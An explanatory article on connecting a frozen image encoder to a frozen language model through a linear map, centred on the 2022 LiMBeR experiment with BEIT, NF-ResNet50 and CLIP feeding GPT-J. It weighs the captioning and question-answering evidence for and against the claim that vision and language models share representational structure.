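# What it shows that a linear map can connect a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model

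## How a frozen image encoder is connected to a frozen language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into one or more vectors (lists of numbers). Engineers usually build the two separately, from different data. A language model trained only on text can describe photographs if a small trained map converts the encoder's vectors into inputs for the model. In the simplest case, the map is one matrix multiplication. Both networks stay frozen, meaning their weights do not change while the map is trained.

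Researchers disagree about why this works. Some take it as a sign that networks trained on images and networks trained on text learn similar representations of the world. Others think that a language model can decode almost any orderly input. Much of the disagreement depends on what the map can do and what objective it is trained on.

### From picture to caption

BEIT, the encoder that Bao, Dong and colleagues introduced in *BEiT* (2021), is a good worked example because it learned from images alone, without captions or class names. It cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels square, and passes them through a stack of layers in which every patch's vector picks up information from the other patches. The output is 196 vectors, $v_1$ to $v_{196}$, one per patch, and in the large version of the network each vector holds 1,024 numbers. Bao and colleagues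 hid about 40 per cent of the patches and trained the network to predict codes for the missing ones from a visual vocabulary of 8,192 entries.

The language model in the example is GPT-J. Its tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a table supplies one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model card for EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B* lists 50,257 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 28 layers. The space of these input vectors is the model's embedding space. After the table look-up, the layers compute only with vectors. *MAGMA* (Eichenberg, Black and colleagues, 2021) points out that a transformer, the type of network to which GPT-J belongs, accepts any sequence of vectors of the right length. This makes the whole scheme possible, because the layers process a vector in the same way whether or not it came from the table.

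The trained map, or projection, supplies such vectors from outside the table. For each patch it computes

$$p_i = W v_i + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix of 4,096 × 1,024 weights and $b$ a list of 4,096 more. The same $W$ and $b$ serve every patch of every picture. The results stand before the text, so that the language model's input, in the notation of Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, is the sequence $[p_1, \dots, p_{196}, e_1, \dots, e_m]$, with $e_1$ to $e_m$ the ordinary table vectors of the text.

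Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) joined these two networks in this way in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* and named the method LiMBeR. The trained part, $W$ and $b$, has about 4.2 million weights, or roughly one for every 1,440 of GPT-J's 6.05 billion. The picture takes up 196 of the 2,048 positions that GPT-J can process at once, about as many as a paragraph of text. The CLIP encoder used in the same experiments instead produces 144 vectors of 3,072 numbers each. Some encoders produce a single summary vector for the whole picture, which a wider matrix then turns into two or more input vectors.

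In GPT-J, information passes only from earlier positions to later ones. A caption can therefore depend on every image patch before it, but a question placed after the patches cannot affect how GPT-J processes them.

To get a caption, Merullo and colleagues put the words "A picture of" after the image vectors and let the model continue. Eichenberg and colleagues report that adding these words to their own system, with the same trained weights, raised its score on COCO, a standard set of photographs with human captions, from 7.5 to 57.1. The score is CIDEr, which rewards informative words shared with the human captions (some papers multiply it by 100, as here). A model can therefore score poorly even if it has the information needed for a caption, because it continues with some other kind of text.

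### What training changes

The projection starts out useless and learns from pictures that already have captions. For a picture with caption tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the captioning loss is

$$L(W,b) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid p_1, \dots, p_n, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the frozen language model gives to the actual next token, and $n$ is the number of image vectors. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the average over many captions.

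To lower it, the training program needs to know how each image vector should move. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing this, starts from the error on the caption and works back through all the layers of the language model to its input. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, used this route to train an image encoder. The result for each image vector is a gradient $g_i$, the direction in embedding space in which a small move of $p_i$ would raise the loss fastest. Since $p_i = W v_i + b$, the gradients for the trainable weights follow at once:

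$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_i g_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_i g_i$$

The program uses the language model's weights to calculate every $g_i$ but updates only $W$ and $b$, so the projection adapts to a fixed language model.

No term in this loss compares $p_i$ with the table vector of any word. The vector for a patch of dog fur may be anywhere in embedding space, near the vector for "dog" or far from every word, as long as the model then gives "dog" a higher probability where the caption has it. The loss also does not reward preserving the encoder's arrangement of concepts. If that arrangement is preserved, it is because it was useful or because a linear map could not easily destroy it.

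Training on this loss also teaches the map to carry over some details of the picture and not others. Language models predict a large part of any caption from the words already written, so a detail lowers the loss only where it makes the next token easier to predict, and details that captioners leave out don't lower it at all.

The procedure takes little compute by the standards of the field. Merullo and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps on batches of 2,048 images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3 million captioned web images. This came to roughly ten passes through the data and took under two days on 16 processors. Training took one day on one processor in *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2023).

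### Image prompts as soft prompts

Researchers trained input vectors for frozen language models on text tasks before they applied the method to images. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) adapted a frozen model to tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions. Instead of writing an instruction in words, they placed free vectors, 100 by default, before the text and trained them by backpropagation. These vectors, called a soft prompt, need not match the vector of any real token, so there may be no text a user could type to produce the same input. Lester and colleagues found that the vocabulary tokens nearest to the trained vectors formed tight clusters of related words, such as several forms of "technology", but the prompts made little sense when read as sequences.

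The projected vectors $p_1$ to $p_n$ are also a soft prompt, but they change from image to image. A soft prompt computed from one image is an image prompt. Lester and colleagues could set every number in their prompt freely, whereas the image determines every number in an image prompt once $W$ and $b$ are fixed. The same $W$ and $b$ have to work for all images, so any difference between two image prompts comes from a difference in the encoder's vectors.

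The term $b$ is the exception, since it adds the same vector for every picture and so works like an ordinary soft prompt. It can shift the model towards caption-like text without conveying anything about the image. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues measured how much such a constant prompt can achieve by training a copy of their system on blacked-out pictures. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the copy answered 26.2 per cent correctly, and the system with real pictures answered 29.5 per cent correctly. With four worked examples in the input, the scores were 33.3 and 38.2 per cent. This was an early system whose encoder had learned only from captions, but the small margins suggest that a connected model's correct answers do not all depend on the picture.

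### What a linear map can and cannot do

Each number in $p_i$ is a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in $v_i$, plus a constant. Multiplying by any matrix rotates the vector (possibly reflecting it too), stretches or shrinks it separately along each axis, and rotates the result into the output space. If the stretching factor along an axis is zero, the map discards that direction. In the BEIT example, the outputs lie in a slice of at most 1,024 dimensions within the 4,096-dimensional embedding space.

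In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) carry out these operations one at a time, computing a projection by formula without any captioned pictures. They find the 512 directions along which the encoder's vectors vary most, and do the same for the language model's token vectors. A matrix rotates the first set onto the second, matching directions in order of variation, then rescales each to match the spread on the language side and drops all other directions. Adding a constant vector then shifts the average to match that of the token vectors. A fixed nonlinear function follows, so the complete map is not quite linear. When the whole system, including the language model, was trained further, starting from this map worked about as well as starting from a trained projection. The result therefore doesn't show how well such a map would work with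 a frozen language model.

A linear map cannot make two classes separable by a flat boundary unless they were already separable that way in the encoder's output. Suppose a flat boundary separates dogs from cats after the projection, so that some weighted sum $u \cdot p + c$ is positive for dogs and negative for cats. Substituting $p = Wv + b$ gives $(W^{\top}u) \cdot v + (u \cdot b + c)$, which is a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers plus a constant, so a flat boundary must already have separated the two classes in the encoder's vectors. If an encoder represented cats by making exactly one of two numbers large, and dogs by making both or neither large, no choice of $W$ would let a flat boundary separate them.

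Encoders hold some information in forms that are hard to read off linearly. Bao and colleagues tested the large version of BEIT with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's internal vectors, on the 1,000 categories of the image collection ImageNet. The probe reached 73.5 per cent accuracy, and only with vectors from the 14th of 24 layers. Training the entire encoder on the task raised accuracy to 85.2 per cent. Some of that 11.7-point gain is new learning, so it overstates what the linear probe missed.

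Only the projection is required to be linear. The 28 GPT-J layers after it are nonlinear and could in principle separate classes that are not linearly separable in the encoder's output. They were trained only on text, not on vectors from an image encoder, so they are less likely to do much of this separation. Because they might, a good caption is weaker evidence about the encoder than a good linear probe result.

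A linear map $W$ need not preserve distances. Two patches with nearby encoder vectors can end up far apart after projection if they differ along a direction that $W$ stretches, and two distant patches can land on the same point if $W$ maps their difference to zero. Only a map that stretches all directions equally keeps distances in proportion. However, every linear map preserves equality between steps. If the step from cat to kitten equals the step from dog to puppy among the encoder's vectors, the two steps are also equal in the embedding space.

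Requiring the map to be linear hardly constrains how the image encoder's space relates to the language model's when there are few concepts. A map of the form $Wv + b$ from 1,024 dimensions can send 1,025 points to any 1,025 targets, provided that none of the points lies in the flat space through the others. So, barring coincidences, some $W$ and $b$ would carry the average vectors for ImageNet's 1,000 categories to a thousand targets in any order, including one that put poodles next to fire engines. Such a map would have to stretch some directions enormously, which would also magnify the ordinary variation between one poodle and the next. Real pictures scatter widely around their averages, and captions mention far more than a thousand things, so linearity does impose some constraint in practice, though how much is an empirical question.

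### From *Frozen* to current systems

Earlier systems trained more than the map between the image encoder and the language model. In 2021, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues built *Frozen*, which kept a language model of 7 billion parameters fixed but trained the image encoder from scratch, so that the encoder could learn to produce vectors the language model could use. When they also trained the language model, accuracy on VQAv2 without examples fell from 29.5 to 24.0 per cent. Eichenberg and colleagues built MAGMA on GPT-J. They continued training a pretrained CLIP encoder and inserted adapters, which are small trainable modules, between the parts of the language model's layers. The map was linear in both systems, and Eichenberg and colleagues found no improvement when they tried nonlinear ones.

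Merullo and colleagues also froze the encoder and used no adapters, so they trained only the projection. Koh and colleagues kept both networks frozen in FROMAGe, which can also reply with pictures it retrieves from a collection. They trained three linear maps and the vector of one special token that stands for an image.

Engineers have since moved away from this arrangement. According to *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026), the widely used LLaVA began with a single linear layer, LLaVA-1.5 replaced it with a small nonlinear network of two layers, and many later systems adopted that design. Another family of connectors compresses the image into a fixed number of vectors, 32 in one well-known case. Engineers also now train more than the projection. Gröger and colleagues describe the standard recipe as a first stage that trains the projection alone and a second that trains the full model. *GroundAnything*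 (2026) follows this recipe, first training the projection on image captions while everything else stays frozen, then training all parts together on text and images.

There are exceptions. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, found that training only the projection was enough for strong results on three-dimensional objects and avoided the loss of existing language-model skills that joint training caused. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, connected a frozen encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters, through a nonlinear projection with 50 million parameters. The system scored 56.8 per cent on MMMU-Pro, a hard test of questions with images, compared with 42.3 per cent for the same language model without the images.

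The fully frozen set-up is now used mainly for research. Once a language model has been trained on images, researchers can't tell whether it processes them using what it learned from text or what it learned afterwards. Krojer and colleagues froze both networks in nine combinations of encoder and language model to study what happens to image vectors inside a language model.

### Two explanations and four claims

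On the shared-structure view, the projection works because vision and language models organise concepts in similar ways, so a linear map is enough to align them. This is the hypothesis Merullo and colleagues set out to test. On the soft-prompt view, it works because a language model can be made to decode almost any well-separated input vectors, and training finds a code that the model happens to decode as the right words.

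Writers on the subject often slide between four claims, which run from modest to ambitious:

1. The encoder's vectors linearly carry what captions mention, so that weighted sums of their numbers reveal objects, colours and scenes.
2. One linear map, the same for all pictures, can put this information where a frozen language model can use it.
3. Concepts stand in the same relations in both spaces. If the encoder places wolves nearer to dogs than to buses, so does the language model, before anyone has trained a map between them.
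4. The language model handles image prompts with the features it uses for text, so that a patch of dog activates the same internal directions as the word "dog".

Both views are compatible with claims 1 and 2, but they differ on claim 3. Claim 4 could be true on either view, because a learned code that makes the model write "dog" may well do so by activating the same features as the word "dog".

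## The 2022 LiMBeR experiment with three image encoders

Merullo and colleagues tested the shared-structure view by swapping the image encoder while keeping GPT-J and the training procedure fixed. Their three encoders differ in language supervision, meaning how much an encoder's training used captions, class names or other words.

### The encoders and their controls

BEIT had no language supervision. It was trained on pictures from ImageNet-22k, a large collection of labelled photographs, without using the labels. NF-ResNet50 learned to sort pictures into 1,000 ImageNet classes, which come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. The classes were given as numbers, so its training data contained no English words. But the classes follow distinctions between English nouns, so Merullo and colleagues count them as indirect language supervision. CLIP was trained on full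 captions and learned to place each picture close to its own caption in a shared space.

Caption training has already arranged CLIP's output to suit descriptions in words, so it is not very surprising that a language model can use it. BEIT is the crucial case because whatever its vectors have in common with GPT-J must have come from separate training on pictures and text. The separation isn't perfect, since ImageNet's compilers gathered photographs by category, and the pictures therefore tend to centre on things that have names. But nothing in BEIT's training indicated which pictures belonged together.

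The experiment also has several controls. A second NF-ResNet50 and a second BEIT kept their random starting weights, so they had learned nothing about pictures. A third BEIT had extra training on ImageNet-22k's class labels. To compare LiMBeR with systems that train more than the projection, Merullo and colleagues also trained one NF-ResNet50 on the captions, much as *Frozen* did. They also trained their own version of MAGMA, in which CLIP's weights and a set of adapters were trained along with the projection.

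### Captioning scores

The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO and on NoCaps, a set of photographs with many kinds of object that COCO lacks.

| Encoder | What the encoder learned from | Vectors per image | COCO | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet50, random weights | nothing | 2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| BEIT, random weights | nothing | 196 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| BEIT | images | 196 | 22.3 | 18.9 |
| NF-ResNet50 | class labels | 2 | 36.2 | 28.5 |
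| BEIT, fine-tuned | images, then class labels | 196 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| CLIP | captions | 144 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| NF-ResNet50, still learning | class labels, then captions | 2 | 35.3 | 27.3 |
| MAGMA (CLIP still learning, plus adapters) | captions | 144 | 47.5 | 38.7 |

With a random encoder, GPT-J still writes fluent captions, but they have little to do with the picture, so scores near 5 serve as the lower baseline. One sample caption that Merullo and colleagues print for a picture of a woman taking notes at a laptop is "the man who was killed in the attack". A random encoder still produces different vectors for different pictures, so some information about the picture survives, but evidently in a form that a linear map and a frozen GPT-J could not use.

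The random BEIT and the pretrained BEIT have the same architecture, the same number of vectors and a projection of the same size. The 17-point difference between their scores therefore measures what BEIT learned from unlabelled pictures that a linear map could pass on. Any argument from BEIT to shared structure has to rest on this difference.

Fine-tuning BEIT on class labels raised its score by a further 29 points, with the architecture, the pictures and the number of vectors unchanged. This is the experiment's cleanest evidence that language supervision matters, but it doesn't show why labels help. Fine-tuning is extra training, and it also teaches the network to represent otters in one region of its space and weasels in another. Perhaps any objective that separated pictures as sharply would help as much, even if the categories had no names.

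The fine-tuned BEIT also complicates the pattern of scores rising as training goes from no words to labels to captions. It was never trained on captions, yet it came within 4 points of CLIP on COCO and beat it on NoCaps. It also beat NF-ResNet50 by 15 points on COCO, although both were trained on class labels. The two differ in architecture, number of classes and number of vectors passed to GPT-J, and any of these could account for the gap. For the same reason, the 19-point gap between NF-ResNet50 and CLIP can't be attributed to captions alone.

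The last two rows of the table test whether training more than the projection helps, and in this experiment it did not. MAGMA, which uses the same encoder and language model as the frozen CLIP system, scored 7 points lower on COCO, and further training of NF-ResNet50 brought no gain. Merullo and colleagues conclude that training either the image encoder or the language model has relatively little benefit, but that may hold only for their settings. Eichenberg and colleagues compared versions of MAGMA trained on a different set of captioned images. The version without adapters scored 36.7 on COCO, and the best version with them scored 46.3.

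All these scores are low compared with those of dedicated captioning systems. Eichenberg and colleagues list 143.3 as the best COCO result of the time and reached 91.2 after fine-tuning MAGMA. Much of the difference probably comes from style, because systems fine-tuned on COCO captions learn to write the way its annotators did. LiMBeR learned from web captions, and CIDEr penalises wording such as "my bike" even when the picture shows a bike.

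For this reason the experiment also used CLIPScore, which compares a caption with the picture and gives some credit to a caption that has "lake" where people wrote "pool". On COCO the random NF-ResNet50 scored 49.5, BEIT 63.6, NF-ResNet50 68.9 and CLIP 76.2. BEIT is much closer to NF-ResNet50 on CLIPScore than on CIDEr. CLIPScore relies on a CLIP model, so it may be biased towards captions that come from CLIP's vectors, but that would not explain BEIT's result. This result suggests that many of BEIT's captions are vague or slightly wrong, but few are completely unrelated to the picture.

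### Wrong animals and near misses

Some of the errors look like near misses. With BEIT, the language model described a giraffe as "a peacock in the garden" and a tennis racket as a baseball bat. Merullo and colleagues picked those examples by hand, so they also ran a systematic test on 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Each kind was annotated for 85 properties, such as having claws, having stripes or living in the jungle. They counted a caption as correct if it contained the animal's name. CLIP's captions were correct 59 per cent of the time, NF-ResNet50's 43 per cent, BEIT's 13 per cent and the random NF-ResNet50's 0.4 per cent.

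They then examined the captions that got the animal wrong, using Wu-Palmer similarity, which measures how close two words are in WordNet's hierarchy and equals 1 for identical meanings. For each wrong caption, they scored the word closest to the true animal. The scores averaged 0.80 for BEIT, 0.81 for NF-ResNet50 and 0.79 for CLIP, and the researchers describe the mistaken animals as highly similar to the right ones.

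This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an animal picked at random from the 50 scores 0.76, only 0.04 less than BEIT. The random score is high because all 50 animals are mammals, so any two are close in WordNet. BEIT's advantage is also inconsistent, since its wrong captions scored well above chance for gorillas (0.91 against 0.72) but below chance for blue whales, humpback whales and bats.

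Comparing the animals' annotated properties supports the claim better. Merullo and colleagues scored how well the properties of any animals mentioned in a caption matched those of the animal in the picture. The score, average precision, is 1 when every property the true animal has ranks above every property it lacks. Random choice scores 0.71 and the random NF-ResNet50 0.74, while BEIT scores 0.89, NF-ResNet50 0.96 and CLIP 0.98. For blue whales, BEIT scores 1.00 and random choice 0.42.

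The whale results seem to conflict because the two scores cover different captions. The WordNet score includes captions that name none of the 50 animals, but the property score leaves them out. Many of BEIT's blue-whale captions probably named no close relative in WordNet, and those that did name one of the 50 probably named another sea mammal. The property score also counts correct names along with mistakes, which favours CLIP. Even allowing for these differences, BEIT's captions convey a good deal about the sort of animal in the picture.

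The encoders' own vectors fit this reading. When Merullo and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, the vectors from NF-ResNet50 and CLIP formed tight clusters for single kinds of animal. BEIT's vectors divided most clearly between animals that live in water and the rest. BEIT's training did not reward separating animals that look alike but have different names.

The same thing happened with everyday objects. For the 50 most common nouns in COCO captions, BEIT's captions contained the right word less often than the other two pretrained encoders' captions did. But in four of five groups of nouns, the closest word in BEIT's captions was about as close to the right word as theirs, or closer. For a bus, for instance, BEIT's captions tended to name some other vehicle. Random pairs of words score only about 0.4 on this measure of closeness, so this comparison is harder to dismiss than the WordNet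 comparison of mammals.

The captions don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that all three encoders transfer visual properties equally well. The SPICE metric scores a caption's objects, attributes and relations separately. For attributes such as adjectives, CLIP scored 3.8 out of 100, NF-ResNet50 1.7 and BEIT 1.3, and all three scored below 1 for colours. These low scores mean that GPT-J's free captions included few of the attributes that people mention.

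### Linear probes on the encoders

BEIT's failure to produce the right names could have either of two causes. Its vectors might not separate otters from weasels in a form that a linear map can use. Or the vectors might separate the two animals well, but GPT-J's input space might have no matching arrangement for the projection to map them onto. To find out which, Merullo and colleagues trained linear probes on each encoder's vectors, without a language model.

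On COCO's 80 kinds of object, BEIT's probe did worse than the NF-ResNet50 and CLIP probes but far better than the probe for the random NF-ResNet50. This suggests that the encoder is the main source of the trouble. The team also trained probes on 12 broad groups, such as vehicles and furniture, expecting BEIT to come closer to the other encoders there. BEIT did well on a few groups but didn't come closer overall, which doesn't fit the idea that it encodes an object's broad category but not its exact one.

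The researchers then trained probes on LiMBeR's training images, using object words in the captions as labels. The resulting dataset had 782,794 images and 53 kinds of object. GPT-J's captions generally mentioned the objects that the probe could identify, so information that an encoder represents linearly usually reaches the language model. This supports the modest claims that encoders linearly represent what captions mention and that one map can pass this information to GPT-J. The experiment does not test whether concepts are related to each other in the same way in both spaces.

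The results for BEIT were again hard to interpret. Its probe transferred badly from web images to COCO photographs, and GPT-J's captions named the objects better than the probe did. GPT-J's nonlinear layers may recover distinctions that a linear classifier misses, GPT-J may infer objects from the rest of the scene, or the probe may simply have been poor. Merullo and colleagues draw no conclusion about BEIT from this comparison.

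The order reversed on another image collection, CIFAR-100, where BEIT's probe scored 0.57 out of 1 and NF-ResNet50's scored 0.47. The images in CIFAR-100 are only 32 pixels on each side, and Merullo and colleagues suggest that BEIT handles blur better. BEIT's vectors therefore don't always contain less category information than NF-ResNet50's.

### Answers to questions about pictures

Questions can test for details that the language model could leave out of a caption. On VQAv2, Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-J an image prompt and a question, preceded by up to four worked examples, and scored the first word of its reply. With four examples, a blind baseline, in which GPT-J received the questions but no images, scored 36.99 per cent. The random NF-ResNet50 scored 37.43, BEIT 31.72, NF-ResNet50 39.17 and CLIP 40.34.

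So the best frozen encoder added 3.4 points to what GPT-J could do without any picture. BEIT's pictures made the answers worse.

The method looks better without worked examples, with CLIP scoring 33.3 and the blind model 20.6. But the random encoder got 25.3, slightly more than BEIT's 24.9 and almost 5 points above the blind model. Its prompts carry almost no usable information about the picture, so its gain over the blind model must come mostly from a change in how GPT-J phrases its replies. Only the first word of a reply counts, so a correct answer such as "He is surfing a wave" is marked wrong. Worked examples teach the model to reply briefly, and most of the random encoder's advantage disappears when they are included.

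CLIP's overall margin is small, but the differences on particular kinds of question are large and go in opposite directions. The next table shows percentage accuracy on several kinds of question when the model is given four examples.

| Question begins | Blind | Random NF-ResNet50 | BEIT | NF-ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What animal is | 10.2 | 10.8 | 16.8 | 28.6 | 63.6 |
| What sport is | 22.0 | 24.9 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 67.6 |
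| What room is | 15.0 | 19.9 | 24.0 | 39.3 | 65.9 |
| What color is the | 30.5 | 33.1 | 28.9 | 34.0 | 40.3 |
| Is the | 64.1 | 64.8 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 61.1 |
| How many | 33.6 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 34.8 | 23.3 |

These figures show a fairly clear pattern, although Merullo and colleagues noticed no significant one. CLIP's image prompts help a great deal when the answer is the name of a prominent thing or scene. They lower accuracy on counting questions and on almost every kind of yes-or-no question, which together make up a large part of the test. Without a picture, GPT-J already gets more than 60 per cent right on most kinds of yes-or-no question, so its accuracy has less room to rise and more room to fall.

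MAGMA uses the same encoder and the same number of vectors, and it scored 32.0 on counting and 65.3 on questions beginning "Is the", so the losses don't show that the pictures lacked the answers. Its adapters and retrained encoder seem to have prevented most of the losses. A frozen model given hundreds of unfamiliar input vectors may lose some of its ability to follow the examples.

BEIT's prompts could be doing the same damage on a larger scale. Four worked examples and the question include five pictures, which BEIT turns into 980 vectors, nearly half of what GPT-J can process at once. NF-ResNet50 turns them into ten. When the number of examples rose from two to four, BEIT's accuracy fell from 34.7 to 31.7 per cent, while NF-ResNet50's improved. Testing a random BEIT with equally long prompts would help to separate the effect of length from the effect of content, but the published question-answering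 results don't include this test. On the sports questions, BEIT scores 15 points higher than the blind model and matches NF-ResNet50, which shows that its prompts convey some content.

### Differences that the design left uncontrolled

Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not equalise prompt length, because they lacked the computing power. They argue that this should matter little, because the *Frozen* team had varied prompt length within a small range and seen only modest effects. But LiMBeR's range is far wider, from 2 vectors to 196, and Eichenberg and colleagues had warned that prompt length might confound their own comparison of encoders. The projection also varied in size, from 4.2 million weights for BEIT to about 12.6 million for CLIP and 16.8 million for NF-ResNet50.

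Some of the conclusions hold despite these differences in prompt length and projection size. NF-ResNet50 beat BEIT at captioning with two vectors to BEIT's 196, so BEIT's weaker result was not due to having too few vectors. The three versions of BEIT have the same prompt length and projection size, so the differences don't affect comparisons among them. They most weaken the comparison between NF-ResNet50 and CLIP.

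Captions can also get credit for details that didn't come from the image. If an image prompt conveys "beach", GPT-J may mention someone building a sandcastle, because sandcastles often follow beaches in text, and the picture may happen to contain one. Merullo and colleagues call this runoff and consider its scope very limited. Their blind baseline guards against it in question answering, but captioning has no equivalent. The random encoders show what GPT-J produces with no usable hint, but not how much it could guess correctly from a single correct word. Judging BEIT's captions would require knowing this, because its prompts often convey something true and general. With BEIT, a row of cows behind a fence became "a horse being led through the streets". The prompt conveyed an animal, and GPT-J apparently supplied the streets.

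CLIP also had far more training data than BEIT, about 400 million captioned images. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that difference between CLIP and DINO, an encoder that learns from images alone, by training both on the same pictures with the same architecture. The two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP's vectors were more sensitive to object categories and to writing in the picture, while DINO's were more sensitive to colours and styles. When each encoder was built into a vision-language model and tested on 20 question-answering benchmarks, CLIP did better on tasks that involved reading text, and DINO was slightly ahead on tasks that depend mainly on looking. BEIT's poor results in LiMBeR are therefore probably partly due to its particular way of learning, and cannot be generalised to every encoder trained without words.

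The score also depends on the training objective. Park, Lee and Sohn (2024), in *Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction*, also trained a single linear layer on Conceptual Captions between frozen networks, but they added a second term to the captioning loss. This term pushes a picture and its caption towards the same words in the language model's vocabulary. With the CLIP encoder and GPT-J that LiMBeR had used, the COCO score rose from 54.9 to 75.3. A LiMBeR score is therefore a lower bound on how well a linear map can perform, and a poor measure of how similar two spaces are.

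Park and colleagues also report a captioning score of 50.7 for BEIT with a language model of only 1.3 billion parameters, against LiMBeR's 22.3, and 45.7 per cent on VQAv2 with four examples, against 31.7. They describe the encoder as pretrained on images only. If it was never trained on class labels, most of BEIT's apparent handicap in captioning came from the way LiMBeR trained the projection. But BEIT also exists in versions fine-tuned on labels, and LiMBeR's fine-tuned version scored almost exactly 50.7, so the version they used is worth confirming.

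### From "functionally equivalent" to "similar enough"

The paper's central claim became weaker between versions. The abstract that Merullo and colleagues posted in September 2022 gives the hypothesis that the two kinds of model learn representations that are "functionally equivalent (up to a linear transformation)". In the last version, from March 2023, the abstract calls them "similar enough that this can be achieved with a linear map". The introduction first described evidence that the representation spaces are "structurally very similar", and the last version drops "very".

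The first version also contained a mathematical error. In three places Merullo and colleagues called a linear projection distance-preserving, which most linear maps are not, and they gave this as the reason to expect success if the two spaces had similar structure. If the claim had been true, a successful projection would have preserved the distances between the encoder's concepts in GPT-J's input space, and it would have been easier to infer shared structure from a good caption. The published introduction appeals to the simplicity of a linear map, which is a much looser argument.

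The revision improved the evidence by adding results for the random BEIT and the fine-tuned BEIT, which allow the two comparisons that hold BEIT's architecture constant.

The method section of the published text still includes the hypothesis that the representations are "equivalent, up to a linear transformation". Both abstracts end with the conclusion that language models encode concepts in a way structurally similar to vision models, even vision models trained only on images. Park and colleagues use the stronger wording when they credit LiMBeR with demonstrating that well-learned visual and text representations are functionally equivalent, and the conference's page for the paper still carries the first abstract.

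## The case that vision and language models share structure

Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if a language model organises what it encodes about the visible world in the way an image encoder does, a linear map should be enough to carry visual information from one to the other. A linear map was enough to produce rough captions, and they took this as a sign that the two are organised alike. That conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone, since a linear map might also work between two spaces organised differently. The success counts as evidence for similar structure only if it would be surprising without it, so the argument needs a reason to expect a linear map to fail between such spaces.

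### The argument step by step

Proponents of the shared-structure view point to how little the experiment adds. Neither network changed, so everything the system encodes about pictures and English was there before anyone connected them. The only new part is a matrix, which can't create a linear separation that the encoder's vectors lacked. If the system's captions distinguish dogs from cats, the encoder's vectors probably separated them already. This supports claim 1, that the encoder's vectors linearly encode what captions mention.

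The map also works on pictures it was not trained on. Memorising pictures and their captions would not help with new ones, so the matrix must have captured a regularity that holds beyond the training examples. This supports claim 2, that a single map can put the information where a frozen language model can use it.

The argument then moves to claim 3, that concepts stand in the same relations in both spaces. A matrix can't place every visual distinction independently, at least when there are many more distinctions than dimensions. If a text-trained model can still describe those distinctions correctly after the mapping, it must already have arranged them much as the image encoder does. Claim 4, that image prompts activate the features the model uses for words, doesn't follow from these steps, though people who hold this view would expect it to be true.

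Merullo and colleagues also cite BEIT's confusion of similar animals as evidence that the similarity between language models and image-only encoders is mostly limited to coarse perceptual concepts. But these mistakes would occur without any shared structure. If BEIT gives two sea mammals almost the same vectors, any system trained on those vectors will confuse them, including a classifier whose labels are arbitrary numbers.

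### Why text might contain the layout of the visible world

People who can see wrote most of the text that language models learn from. They write that lemons are yellow and that wolves look like dogs, and a model that predicts their words well has to learn some of these regularities.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) generalised this idea. They propose that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on the same statistical model of the reality that produced the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with pictures and texts as shadows of one world. They suggest three pressures towards convergence: fewer representations work as a network has to solve more tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They cite LiMBeR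 as part of the supporting evidence.

They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. This world is a sequence of separate events, and each event has exactly one picture and one description. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, its vectors $f$ end up satisfying

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

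where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur near each other and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is positive for things that occur together more often than chance. Because pictures and descriptions both correspond one to one with events, these probabilities are the same for both. A learner that gets only pictures and a learner that gets only text therefore arrive at the same dot products, apart from the constant.

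This result would explain why a linear projection works. The constant cancels out of the squared distance between two vectors, $f(a) \cdot f(a) + f(b) \cdot f(b) - 2 f(a) \cdot f(b)$, so distances between concepts are equal in the two spaces. Two sets of points with equal distances differ only by a rotation, perhaps a reflection, and a shift, and a map of the form $Wv + b$ can represent all of these.

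The real world departs from these assumptions. Pictures contain details that no description mentions, and Huh and colleagues ask what picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect similarity to be limited by how much information images and text share. The derivation also covers only contrastive learners, which BEIT and GPT-J are not, although Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on prediction learn co-occurrence too. The similarity they measured between real vision and language models was 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot.

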